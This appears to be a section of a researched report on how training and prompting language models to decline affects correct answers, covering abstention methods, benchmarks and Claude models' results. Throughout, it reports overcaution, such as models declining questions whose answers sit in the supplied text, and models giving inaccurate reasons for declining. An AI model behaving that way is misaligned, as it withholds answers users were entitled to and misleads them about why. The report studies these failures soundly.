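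## Does making a model decline more often always cost it correct answers?

No, though it often does. A model can make fewer false statements by requiring more confidence before it answers, which loses correct answers, or by getting better at telling which of its answers would be wrong, which need not lose any. Training experiments since Claude 2.1 have produced both results. One model lost almost nine in ten of its correct answers on a science test. Another made over two thirds fewer errors on a different test and answered slightly more questions correctly.

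### Threshold and discrimination

Suppose that a model's best guess would be right on 50 questions out of 100 and wrong on the other 50. The model has only a rough signal of which is which, and the signal sorts the questions into three groups. Here are a weak signal and a better one:

| Invented results if the model answered everything | High confidence | Medium confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
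| Weak signal | 30 right, 10 wrong | 15 right, 15 wrong | 5 right, 25 wrong |
| Better signal | 45 right, 10 wrong | 3 right, 12 wrong | 2 right, 28 wrong |

With the weak signal, the model's guesses are right 75%, 50% and 17% of the time in the three groups. With the better one, they are right 82%, 20% and 7% of the time. If the model answers only the groups above its confidence threshold, the results are:

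| | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Correct answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak signal, threshold of 40% | 45 | 25 | 30 | 5 |
| Weak signal, threshold of 60% | 30 | 10 | 60 | 20 |
| Better signal, threshold of 40% | 45 | 10 | 45 | 5 |

Raising the threshold and improving the signal both reduce the wrong answers from 25 to 10, but only raising the threshold removes correct answers, 15 in total. The quality of the signal, called discrimination, is how well a model's confidence separates the questions it would get right from those it would get wrong.

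A model can be well calibrated without being able to discriminate between its right and wrong answers. If it was 50% confident about each of the 100 questions and got half of them right, it would be perfectly calibrated, but a confidence threshold could only make it answer all of them or none.

To tell the two changes apart, it helps to compare models that decline about equally often, or to check how many of the withheld answers would have been right.

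### Labels that read "I don't know"

R-Tuning, a method from 2024, was an early way to train models to abstain. Developers find the training questions that a model cannot answer reliably, replace the correct answers with "I don't know", and train the model on the new answers. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared their own method with a strict version of R-Tuning. They sampled 256 replies to each question and replaced the answer only if all 256 were wrong.

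The habit of declining can spread far beyond the relabelled questions. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied R-Tuning to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, using Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. They then tested it on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Before R-Tuning, the model answered 81.7% of the science questions correctly and 18.0% wrongly. Afterwards it answered 10.3% correctly and 1.9% wrongly, and declined 87.8%.

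On the science test, if none of the remaining answers changed, the model withheld 71.4 percentage points of correct answers and 16.1 points of wrong ones. About 82% of the withheld answers were therefore right, the same share as among its answers before the training, as would be expected if it had declined at random. On Natural Questions, by the same calculation, about 27% of the withheld answers were right, compared with 41% of the original answers, so the model had learned to be somewhat selective about declining on the kind of question it trained on. The training made it decline more on the science test without teaching it which of those questions to decline.

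One likely reason is that all the relabelled questions have the same target answer, "I don't know". Training can raise the probability of that answer after those questions by raising it after all questions, and only the answerable examples counteract this. The label also omits the reason for declining. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) suggest in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* that a question with no answer and a question merely too hard for the model give the same training signal, because both end in abstention. Training Claude 2.1 on documents that held too little information would have carried a similar risk, depending on how many answerable examples Anthropic included.

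When a model answers from documents, developers can show it the same question with and without enough evidence. In *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA*, Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026) built four short contexts for each of 2,400 questions. One had no useful evidence, one had part of the evidence needed, one had just enough, and one had enough plus extra material. They trained a small model to start answering once the evidence became sufficient. It favoured answering in 83% of the contexts with just enough evidence, compared with 57% for a version trained in the style of R-Tuning.

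Both versions trained on contexts from the same questions, so the data alone did not determine the result. A third method, which gave the model a special "reject" token, reached 93% and still declined in 92.5% of the insufficient contexts. The study is small and its contexts were at most 1,400 characters long, so it does not show whether any of these methods would work on a 200,000-token document.

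### Rewards for right, unsure and wrong

Reinforcement learning lets developers rank outcomes without prescribing a reply's wording. Wei and colleagues gave a reply 1 point if it was correct, 0 if it declined and −1 if it was wrong. *TIAR* (2026) points out that this is the scoring rule from earlier with a threshold of 50%. The model writes a group of replies to each question, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

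Wei and colleagues compared this reward with other kinds of training on four sets of factual questions. These are the average results for Llama 3.1 8B answering from memory, with the declined share worked out from the other two:

| Training | Correct | False | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only a prompt | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Correct answers as targets | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" labels | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
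| Reward for right or wrong only | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Reward for right, unsure and wrong | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

The models trained with labels and with the three-level reward declined almost equally often, but the one trained with the three-level reward gave 11 percentage points more correct answers and 13 points fewer false ones. A higher threshold for answering cannot produce that difference. Ordinary training on correct answers had also lowered the correct share, from 32.1% to 24.8%, so part of the label-trained model's loss came from teaching it fixed answers, not from the labels themselves.

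Per 100 questions, the model trained with the three-level reward gave about one fewer correct answer and 33 fewer false ones than the untrained model. It gave almost six fewer correct answers than the model rewarded only for being right. Training a model to decline can also improve its recall, which can hide the correct answers lost by declining. When Wei and colleagues supplied relevant documents, the three-level reward raised the share of correct answers from 37.7% to 44.4% and cut false answers from 54.1% to 18.8%. The reward based only on whether answers were right raised the correct share further, to 52.2%.

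### The abstention trap

The same reward can reduce correct answers much more in one training run than in another. Gao and colleagues used the three-level reward to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba. The model then declined to answer 83.0% of the questions in the Natural Questions set, and its correct answers fell from 23.0% to 11.9%. Wei and colleagues used the same model, reward and question set, but correct answers fell only from 27.7% to 23.5%.

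Gao and colleagues call the failure an "abstention trap". Suppose the model gives eight replies, of which six are wrong and earn −1 each, and two decline and earn 0. The average reward is −0.75, so the declining replies are above average and become more likely. Early in training, groups like this outnumber the other groups that affect how often the model declines. If the model eventually declines in all eight replies, they all earn the same reward, and training can't favor one over another.

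Now suppose that one reply is right, five are wrong and two decline. The average is (1 − 5)/8 = −0.5. Declining earns 0, which is above the average, so it still becomes more likely even though one of the model's replies was right. If any reply in a group is right, Gao and colleagues' method gives −1 to the declining replies as well as the wrong ones. The average becomes (1 − 7)/8 = −0.75, and only the right reply is above it. If no reply is right, declining earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1.

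They also begin with a stage in which wrong and declined replies earn the same reward on part of the training data, so that the model practises recalling answers before it learns to withhold them. On Natural Questions, their version of Llama 3.1 8B raised correct answers from 38.7% to 42.7% and cut wrong ones from 55.3% to 16.7%. On the science questions where R-Tuning had done so much damage, correct answers fell only from 81.7% to 80.0%, and wrong ones fell from 18.0% to 10.9%.

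This is good evidence that a model can decline far more often and still answer as many questions correctly. But it doesn't show that declining lost no correct answers, since a version rewarded only for right answers reached 56.3% on Natural Questions, almost 14 points more. Part of the method's advantage over the three-level reward may also come from a lower threshold for answering, since it pushes the model to answer even a question it gets right only once in eight tries. On Natural Questions, the method gave 7.8 points more correct answers than the three-level reward, but also 5.2 points more wrong ones.

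*TIAR* takes a milder approach. Its reward for declining ranges from 1, when every attempt at a question fails, to −1, when every attempt succeeds. The threshold for answering is still a 50% chance of being right, where declining and answering earn the same reward on average, but the model has a stronger incentive to decline below that threshold and to answer above it.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives the collapse mathematically and presents it as a caveat to Kalai and colleagues' proposal to penalise errors more than declined answers. Its remedy resembles an existing method that rewards a model for correct answers and for accurately reporting its confidence. After training, a developer could then choose how confident the model must be to answer, and change that threshold for different users.

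### Declining when documents lack the answer

Claude 2.1 had trouble answering from text it was given, and *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, October 2026) tests that situation more directly. The benchmark contains 1,000 questions about the video game Minecraft. A search program gave each model five passages from the game's wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025. The wiki contained the answers to 700 questions. The other 300 concerned later additions to the game, such as copper horse armour, so the right response was to say that the information was missing. Unlike Kamradt's test, this one penalises both models that guess freely and models that always decline.

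Among the models were two that other researchers had trained with Trust-Align, a method that teaches a model to answer only from retrieved documents and otherwise decline. Thakur and colleagues compared them with the Qwen models they started from:

| Results with five retrieved passages | Correctly declined, of unanswerable questions | Attempted, of answerable questions | Accuracy on answerable questions |
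|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35.7% | About 98% | 49.1% |
| The same, after Trust-Align | 89.3% | 43.6% | 22.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.0% | About 96% | 57.9% |
| The same, after Trust-Align | 89.7% | 42.7% | 24.5% |

(The two approximate figures follow from the accuracy that Thakur and colleagues report for all questions and for attempted questions.)

Trust-Align training greatly increased correct abstention but more than halved accuracy on answerable questions. When the smaller trained model attempted a question, its accuracy was 52.2%, hardly better than the original model's 50.3%. The original model had scored 43.2% on the 395 answerable questions that the trained model declined, so withholding those answers helps only users who need an answer to be more than 43.2% likely to be correct.

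The comparison is somewhat unfair to Trust-Align, because the benchmark lets a model answer from memory when the passages fall short, and Trust-Align trains a model not to. But the search program had found the passage with the answer for 91% of the answerable questions, and the Trust-Align models declined more than 56% of them. They must therefore have declined at least 47% of the answerable questions despite having the right passage, which is the kind of over-abstention Claude 2.1 showed.

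A model can decline answerable questions even without Trust-Align. Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked which animal frightens cave spiders, and it replied that the context did not contain the answer, although the top passage stated that they "are scared of armadillos". It attempted only 78.7% of the answerable questions, the lowest share among the models not specially trained to decline.

Thakur and colleagues conclude that training models to abstain shifts them along a trade-off between declining and answering but doesn't improve the trade-off itself. Their own figures for another model, Abstain-R1, are more encouraging. With Abstain-R1's special prompt, Qwen2.5-3B declined 75.7% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 75.9% of the answerable ones before this training. Reinforcement learning changed these figures to 87.7% and 73.1%. Correct abstention rose 12 points while attempts fell about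 three, so the model looks better at telling the two kinds of question apart, as well as more cautious. Its overall accuracy, 44.9%, was still below the 49.1% that the original model reached with the benchmark's ordinary prompt.

A model can decline most unanswerable questions and still attempt nearly all answerable ones. Gemma 4 31B, a much larger open model from Google, declined 83.3% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 95.7% of the answerable ones. Giving models passages from the wiki also improved both rates. The average share of unanswerable questions correctly declined rose from 17.1% to 56.4% across 40 combinations of model and setting, and attempts at answerable questions rose from 90.6% to 97.3%. The passages gave the models answers they had lacked and made it easier to recognize when information was missing.

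### An instruction not to invent answers

Developers can also ask for caution in the prompt, without any training. The experiment with Balzac's novels mentioned earlier, *Not All Needles Are Found* (Ebrahimzadeh and Salili, 2026), measured how many correct answers this loses. The researchers planted facts in the novels and gave four models 30-question quizzes about them. In the standard prompt, they asked for the most logical answer the text supported. In the strict prompt, they also told the model to answer "Not mentioned" if the information was absent, and ended with "Don't make it up."

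The quizzes measured three things: whether a model could report a planted fact, whether it could draw a conclusion from the facts, and whether it avoided inventing an answer when there was none. The last of these is called faithfulness. With each model's context filled to the limit, the scores changed as follows:

| Standard prompt → strict prompt | Planted facts reported | Correct conclusions | Faithfulness |
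|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5-mini, 272,000 tokens | 89% → 72% | 88% → 68% | 73% → 90% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, 175,000 tokens | 68% → 67% | 48% → 48% | 78% → 77% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2, 128,000 tokens | 99% → 97% | 92% → 94% | 84% → 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 1,000,000 tokens | 99% → 97% | 98% → 99% | 86% → 86% |

Greater caution raised ChatGPT-5-mini's score for faithfulness by 17 points but lowered its scores for reporting facts by 17 points and for drawing conclusions by 20. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili call this loss a "safety tax". They also warn that a model could score 100% for faithfulness by declining every question.

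The sensitivity measure d′ from the discussion of Claude 2.1 shows what the strict prompt changed. Let H be the share of planted facts the model reported, and F the share of questions without an answer for which it invented one, which is 100% minus its faithfulness. For ChatGPT-5-mini,

standard prompt: d′ = z(0.89) − z(0.27) = 1.23 + 0.61 ≈ 1.84

strict prompt: d′ = z(0.72) − z(0.10) = 0.58 + 1.28 ≈ 1.86.

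The two values are nearly the same. The instruction made the model more reluctant to answer but no better at telling whether the novels contained an answer. The estimate is rough, since the model may have answered some of the missed facts wrongly rather than declined, but it matches almost exactly what a change in the threshold for answering would produce.

DeepSeek-v3.2 lost far fewer correct answers from a similar change. The full-length scores probably come from only about 100 answers each, so its three-point gain there could be chance. Over all the lengths tested, its faithfulness rose from 86.7% to 91.2%, while the share of facts it reported fell only from 99.4% to 98.7%. Its d′ was about 3.6 with either prompt, so the instruction did not improve its discrimination either. DeepSeek already separated present facts from absent ones so well that it could raise its threshold for answering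 and lose very few correct answers.

How many correct answers a model loses by being more cautious therefore depends on how clearly it can already tell the two cases apart. The loss also varied with length for ChatGPT-5-mini. The strict prompt lowered its reporting of facts by six points on average across all lengths, but by 17 points at full length, where the facts were harder to find. Claude 2.1 had likewise answered readily from short texts and declined with long ones.

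The added warning hardly affected Claude 4.5 Haiku. The model missed about a third of the planted facts at full length with both prompts, so the warning cannot explain those failures. The failures could still be declined answers, because the table does not separate declined answers from wrong ones.

Telling a model to use only the supplied text can lose even more correct answers. Thakur and colleagues tried such a prompt on a sample of their Minecraft questions, giving the models a single passage for each. The models declined 93% to 99% of the unanswerable questions, but also 33% to 78% of the answerable ones. With a prompt that let them use their own knowledge, they declined only 5% to 19% of the answerable questions. In many of the extra cases, the models were following the instruction correctly, since the passage was the right one for only 46% of the answerable questions. Kamradt's prompt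 had a similar restriction, but his document always contained the answer.

### An option labelled "Unknown"

Giving a model the option to decline can make it decline more, even if the prompt doesn't ask it to be careful. Ling and colleagues gave three commercial models logic problems, each with a set of premises and a conclusion to mark as true or false. They then added "Unknown" as a third option, although every conclusion was definitely true or false. The models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. Adding the same option to ordinary multiple-choice questions with four answers made little difference.

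When Ling and colleagues replaced "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the models chose the irrelevant word almost as often. One wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. The models seem to have learned to use an extra option next to "true" and "false" to express uncertainty.

Ling and colleagues next removed the extra "Unknown" option and repeated the problems that the models had abandoned. The models answered about 66% correctly, which Ling and colleagues take as proof that the models had been able to answer these problems. That conclusion is too strong, because guessing between true and false would already give 50%. Applying the earlier correction for guessing, x + 0.5 × (1 − x) = 0.66, gives x = 0.32, so the models could solve about a third of the abandoned problems. Admitting doubt was reasonable for the rest. A user who wanted an answer only when it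 was at least 75% likely to be right might have preferred "Unknown" for the whole group, although it was a poor choice on a test with no penalty for guessing.

Still, the models' explanations for declining were wrong. When Ling and colleagues asked for a reason, the explanations in at least 94.6% of cases were that the problem was unanswerable, not that the model was unable to solve it. A user who reads that a document "does not provide a definitive answer" should therefore not treat that explanation as evidence about the document.

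The effect also appears to come largely from post-training. Among the smaller versions of Google's Gemma 4, the instruction-trained models chose "Unknown" more often than the base models did, though the gap mostly closed in the larger versions. But the instruction-trained models also solved more problems when they did not decline, so the same training had improved their ability and made them decline more often.

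### Signals inside the model

If a model's internal processing separates answerable from unanswerable questions better than its replies do, developers could improve the replies without teaching the model anything new. Ling and colleagues found some evidence of this gap. In 40.6% of the cases where a model chose "Unknown" for a solvable problem, its written reasoning had already reached the correct answer.

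In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced the computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku for *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* and found a related mechanism. By default, a circuit (a group of connected internal features) leads the model to say it can't answer, but features that respond to familiar names suppress this default. The model answered basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented name. When the researchers artificially switched on the features for a known answer, the model made up a sport for Batkin.

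A model built this way declines by default and answers only if its recognition of a name is strong enough to override that. It may make up an answer when it recognises a name but has not learned the fact someone asks about, and it may decline a question it could have answered if the recognition is too weak. The experiment tested a later model answering from memory, so it does not establish that the same circuit made Claude 2.1 decline to report a sentence in a document.

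In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave mathematics problems with missing or contradictory information to models that reason in writing before they answer. The models often identified the flaw while reasoning but still produced an answer. A simple classifier could usually tell solvable problems from unsolvable ones by reading the models' internal activity, with an accuracy above 80% for most models by the end of the reasoning.

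Liu and colleagues then monitored this signal as a model worked and prompted it to decline when the signal indicated an unsolvable problem. One model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, went from declining 16.9% of the unsolvable problems to 60.9%, while its accuracy on solvable ones fell only from 62.0% to 60.9%. A simpler method that cut the reasoning short raised abstention to only 35.9% and lowered accuracy to 55.3%. Across the five models and two problem sets they tested, Liu and colleagues' method never lowered accuracy by more than about two and a half points.

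The flaws in these mathematics problems are definite and may be easier to recognise than a gap in a long contract. But the result shows that abstention can increase greatly with little loss of correct answers and without retraining the model. The models already had the information they needed to decline more selectively.

### Training that makes models decline less

Post-training can also make models decline less often. Developers of reasoning models often reward only correct final answers, so a wrong answer is penalized no more than a missing one. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect with a benchmark of more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively, drawn from 20 datasets. One question is how much of a drug to give a dog, given the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight.

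On questions they should have declined, two reasoning models declined 24% less often on average than the ordinary assistants from which other developers had made them. This was true even in mathematics, where the reasoning models were better at the answerable problems. They often invented the missing information. For one model, more time to reason raised accuracy on answerable problems but left abstention unchanged or made it worse.

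The developers of the Tülu 3 models released versions from several stages of post-training, which helped locate the change. The early stages, which taught the model to follow instructions and write replies that people prefer, generally improved both accuracy and abstention. Abstention fell at the last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that clear-cut rewards teach a model to give a definite answer regardless of the question.

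A system prompt can partly reverse the loss. When the prompt described the situations in which a model should abstain, both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often, without a significant increase in declining at the wrong time. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that this fixes the underlying weakness, but it shows that asking a model to be more cautious can work without losing many correct answers.

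The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier. In 2026, Thakur and colleagues tested 13 newer models, each with written reasoning on and off. Without documents, reasoning reduced correct abstention by 14 points on average. In more than half of the cases where a model no longer abstained correctly, it answered that the item in the question did not exist. With passages from the wiki, the average change was less than one point, because reasoning made some models more likely to decline and others less likely.

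## Did later Claude models keep the gain in honesty without the reluctance?

Later Claude models largely kept the gain in honesty without the reluctance when answering questions from memory. Claude 3 Opus gave more correct answers and fewer false ones than Claude 2.1, which Anthropic had released less than four months earlier. But the results on long documents are worse. Two Claude 4 models in 2025 again declined to answer from long texts that contained the answer, and it is largely unclear from Anthropic's tests whether its 2026 models do the same.

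### More correct answers and fewer false ones

Anthropic compared Claude 3 Opus with Claude 2.1 on two sets of questions and sorted the replies into correct, incorrect and unsure. One set had 100 obscure questions written by people, such as how Berkeley Bowl got its name. Opus answered 46.5% correctly, almost twice Claude 2.1's share, and gave significantly fewer incorrect answers. Each question in the other set, Multi-factual, required several facts, such as the year Harvey Mudd College opened, who paid for it and when teaching began. Opus got 62.8% of these right, compared with 43.8% for Claude 2.1, and gave about half as many incorrect answers.

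A different confidence threshold can't produce this pattern, so Opus must have had more knowledge, been better at judging which of its answers were right, or both.

The 100 hard questions probably overstate Opus's improvement, because Anthropic chose them to draw dubious or incorrect answers from the Claude 2 family. A model with different gaps in its knowledge would tend to do better on them even if it knew no more overall. The 19-point gain on the Multi-factual questions is better evidence, because Anthropic built those from quotes in articles and checked each one by hand, without selecting for Claude 2's mistakes. But multi-part questions magnify small improvements. If a model gets each part of a three-part question right 76% of the time, it gets all three right about 44% of the time. At 86% per part, that rises to about 64%.

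All of Anthropic's models correctly answered nearly all the easy questions it used to check for over-abstention, so none of them often declines simple questions. The check would be unlikely to detect a model that declines one easy question in fifty, and it provides no evidence about borderline questions, where over-abstention is most likely.

Anthropic also printed an example in which Claude 2.1 gives a wrong answer and Opus hedges, citing its uncertainty. In the other example, Claude 2.1 declines and Opus answers correctly. Opus was more cautious in one case and more willing to answer in the other, as a model with better judgement would be. But these are only two examples, chosen by the developer, so they only illustrate the result. Anthropic added that such hedged answers may be acceptable even when they contain incorrect information, and that its three grades did not allow for this.

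### Knowledge and judgement

Anthropic's results on a multilingual version of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and professional subjects, help separate knowledge from willingness to answer. Models normally pick an option on such exams, so their scores depend much less on how readily they decline to answer. Claude 2.0 scored 63.1%, Claude 2.1 63.4% and Claude 3 Opus 79.1%.

The first two scores support the earlier inference that Claude 2.1 knew about as much as Claude 2.0. Opus clearly knew more. With the usual correction for guessing among four options, its score corresponds to knowing about 72% of the answers, compared with 51% for Claude 2.1. This 21-point difference is close to Opus's 19-point gain on Multi-factual. The tests are too different for the match to mean much, but greater knowledge could plausibly account for all of the additional correct answers.

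It probably doesn't account for the whole drop in false ones. Claude 2.1 failed to give a correct answer to 56.2% of the Multi-factual questions, and Opus to 37.2%. Suppose that Opus had only learned more facts, and that these turned Claude 2.1's false and unsure replies into correct ones in equal proportion. Its false answers would then have fallen to

37.2 / 56.2 ≈ 0.66

of Claude 2.1's number, a drop of about a third. They actually fell by about half. On these assumptions, knowledge explains roughly two thirds of the drop, and the remaining third came from Opus admitting ignorance more often when it didn't know. The estimate is rough, because "about half" is a rounded figure and new knowledge need not replace false and unsure replies evenly. It does fit Anthropic's statement that it had trained the Claude 3 models to make fewer claims that they could identify as false.

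Opus may still have declined less often overall. If Claude 2.1 answered w percent of the Multi-factual questions falsely, it declined 56.2 − w percent of them, and Opus declined 37.2 − w/2 percent. Opus's figure is smaller whenever w is below 38. A model that knows more can decline less often in total while declining a larger share of the questions it can't answer.

### The pizza sentence

In the needle test where every reply began with words introducing a quotation, Claude 3 Opus found nearly all the planted sentences and sometimes commented on them. According to one needle, the International Pizza Connoisseurs Association had determined that the most delicious combination of toppings was figs, prosciutto and goat cheese. Opus quoted the sentence, then wrote that it seemed "very out of place" among documents about programming, startups and finding work you love, and that someone might have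 inserted it as a joke or to test its attention. It added that the documents contained nothing else about pizza toppings.

In this reply, Opus tells the user what the document says and warns that the sentence is doubtful. It answers the question without vouching for a claim that has almost no support, whereas Claude 2.1 had treated these two goals as alternatives.

A model can keep the gain in honesty without the reluctance because a question about a document involves two separate claims, that a sentence is in the text and that the sentence is true or belongs there. A model might be 99% sure of the first and only 10% sure of the second. If it has to settle on one answer, such as whether National Needle Hunting Day exists, doubt about the second claim can stop it from reporting the first, as seems to have happened with Claude 2.1. Opus stated the first claim plainly and expressed doubt about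 the second. To do this, the model only needed to stop treating doubt about a sentence as a reason to reply that the document holds no answer, which didn't require changing any confidence threshold.

The example is weaker evidence about how Opus usually behaved. Anthropic wrote that the model made such remarks "in certain instances" but gave no rate. The prefill had also committed Opus to quoting something, so the example doesn't show that Opus would have reported the sentence without it. Anthropic was mainly interested in the model's ability to recognise that the task was artificial, and thought this ability could become a limitation of the test. A model that suspects it is being tested may not behave as it would with a real contract.

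### Harm refusals fell separately

Claude 2.1 mistakenly refused 35.1% of XSTest prompts as harmful, while Claude 3 Opus refused 9%. Opus also refused fewer than Claude 3 Sonnet and Haiku did. On WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, all three Claude 3 models refused harmless requests much less often than the Claude 2 models did. To detect refusals in its own evaluations, Anthropic had another model grade the replies and also searched them for fixed wording.

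Sonnet and Haiku show how separate harm refusals and abstention are. Their generation was much less prone to mistaken harm refusals than earlier models, yet both declined to answer three quarters of the questions on SimpleQA, a test made up of short, harmless factual questions.

### Declined answers on SimpleQA in 2024

Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, introduced SimpleQA and gave it to four Claude models and four of OpenAI's. They did not include Claude 2.1. Their grading was stricter than Anthropic's advice on hedging, since an answer that contradicted the reference counted as incorrect even if the model expressed doubt. The last column here shows how often each model declined among the questions it did not answer correctly:

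| SimpleQA, 2024 | Correct | Incorrect | Declined | Declined, of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 19.6% | 75.3% | 79% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7% | 19.3% | 75.0% | 80% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5% | 36.9% | 39.6% | 52% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | 49% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6% | 90.5% | 0.9% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 2% |

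The Claude models still declined far more often than these two OpenAI models. Between the smaller models, this was clearly worthwhile. Claude 3 Haiku gave 3.5 percentage points fewer correct answers than GPT-4o mini, but 71 points fewer incorrect ones. If Haiku had answered as often as GPT-4o mini and with the same accuracy, fewer than one in twenty of its additional answers would have been correct.

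The larger models are harder to judge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 9.3 points fewer correct answers than GPT-4o and 24.7 points fewer incorrect ones. If it could have answered as many questions correctly as GPT-4o, about 27% of the answers it withheld would have been right, so its caution suited anyone who wanted an answer only when it was more than 27% likely to be correct. The choice of questions probably lowered GPT-4o's score more than Claude's, because their writers kept a question only if at least one of four replies from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, was incorrect.

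The ranking also depends on the scoring. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues used an F-score, which combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. GPT-4o scored 38.4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 35.0. But an extra answer raises the expected F-score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current score, so Sonnet would have gained from any guess with more than a 17.5% chance of being right. Subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones instead puts Sonnet ahead, with −7 to GPT-4o's −23.

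Claude 3 Opus did not simply inherit Claude 2.1's reluctance. It attempted 60% of the questions and got 61% of those attempts wrong, so it should have declined more often for a user who wants answers that are more likely right than wrong. Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also declined a smaller share of the questions they couldn't answer than Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet did. This may be because a model with more knowledge more often recognises a name without knowing the fact in question, and then guesses confidently.

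### Claude 4 and long inputs

The reluctance with long documents appeared again in July 2025, in tests by Chroma. Chroma planted a sentence saying that the best writing advice the narrator had received from a college classmate was to write every week. It also added as many as four distractors, sentences that resembled the planted one but did not answer the question. One gave a professor's advice, and another gave the classmate's worst advice. Chroma tested each combination at eight input lengths and eleven positions.

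Claude models gave the fewest false answers. When uncertain, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 tended to respond that no answer could be found, whereas GPT models most often gave a confident wrong answer. The Claude models' response was also incorrect, because the needle was in the text. But it probably did less damage than a false answer, since a user told that the advice is missing may look for it, which a user given the professor's advice has no reason to do.

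Chroma found the same habit in a more realistic test, LongMemEval, which asks a model about earlier conversations with a user. It gave each model 306 questions, once with the full history, which averaged about 113,000 tokens, and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. All the models did worse with the full history, and the Claude models showed the largest gap, which Chroma attributed largely to their declining to answer. In one example, the user asked how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and planting tomato saplings. Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the chat history did not provide the dates, although it did.

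This is very close to Claude 2.1's behaviour in 2023. The models could answer from the short version, so they could work out the answer once they had the right passages. In the long version they either missed the passages or found them and remained unsure, and neither Chroma's comparison nor Kamradt's separates these causes. Chroma had also removed the unanswerable questions, so the test penalised models for replying that the history lacked the information and included no questions where that reply would have been correct. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 scored lower on the full history than older Claude models, so the trait had not faded steadily from one version to the next. Letting the models reason in writing first improved their scores notably but did not close the gap between the short and long versions.

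Out-of-place sentences were no longer generally harder to find. In Chroma's tests with Paul Graham's essays, models found sentences about information retrieval more easily than sentences about writing, which suited the essays better. When the sentences were placed in scientific papers, how well they fit made little difference. Chroma's findings cover a range of models, not Claude alone, and it warned against generalising from two topics. Models had more trouble when the text contained other sentences that resembled the answer, and when the question shared fewer words and ideas with the sentence they had to find.

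A little of the earlier reluctance remained in a copying task. Chroma asked models to reproduce long runs of a repeated phrase with one different word among them. Claude Opus 4 made no attempt in 2.89% of trials. In one, it wrote that it could not copy a run of "San Francisco" perfectly because the text contained an error, a single "sf". In another, it refused on grounds of harm, because copying text word for word might reproduce copyrighted material. Chroma counted these non-attempts separately from the scores.

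### The 2026 models on questions from memory

Anthropic still used the 100 hard questions in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, along with two public tests: Google's SimpleQA Verified and AA-Omniscience, which covers about forty economically important subjects. Anthropic again sorted the replies three ways and calculated net scores (correct answers minus incorrect ones). Mythos Preview had the highest net scores, which Anthropic took as a sign of better calibration. The net score alone doesn't show better calibration, because a model can also raise it by knowing more.

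*Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of the system card's charts, gives the shares of correct, incorrect and unsure responses. On the 100 hard questions, Mythos Preview answered 60.1% correctly and was unsure about 12.9%, which leaves 27.0% incorrect. On obscure questions in twelve languages, it was unsure about 55.2% and answered 12.1% incorrectly, which leaves 32.7% correct. It declined more than four times as often on the multilingual questions, but when it did answer, it was right 73% of the time, compared with 69% on the hard questions. A model that used the same threshold for answering both sets could produce this pattern, declining more where it knows less and staying about equally reliable where it answers.

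The same summary lists Claude Opus 4.6 as answering 41% of the 100 hard questions correctly, below the 46.5% that Anthropic had reported for Claude 3 Opus two years earlier. With only 100 questions, the gap could be due to chance, and Anthropic may have changed the questions or the grading since then. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that each new model answers more of these questions correctly than the last.

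In an independent ranking from June 2026, Anthropic's leading public model, Claude Fable 5, stood out for its accuracy rather than for declining to answer. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model came first on AA-Omniscience both in accuracy and in the index that balances correct answers against invented ones, but fifteenth on the non-hallucination rate, which reflects how often a model declines instead of answering incorrectly. A single figure can mislead here, because the non-hallucination rate leaves out correct answers. Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 25 incorrectly, and declines 15, while another answers 20 correctly and 20 incorrectly, and declines 60. The second has the better non-hallucination rate, because it declined 60 of the 80 questions it did not get right (75%), while the first declined 15 of 40 (38%). But the first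 gave 35 more correct answers than wrong ones, while the second gave equal numbers of each.

The next version moved further in that direction. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share one underlying model, gives Mythos 5.1 a net score of 0.57 on the public part of AA-Omniscience, meaning that its share of correct answers exceeded its share of incorrect ones by 57 percentage points. The two shares cannot total more than 100%, so at most 21.5% of its answers were incorrect.

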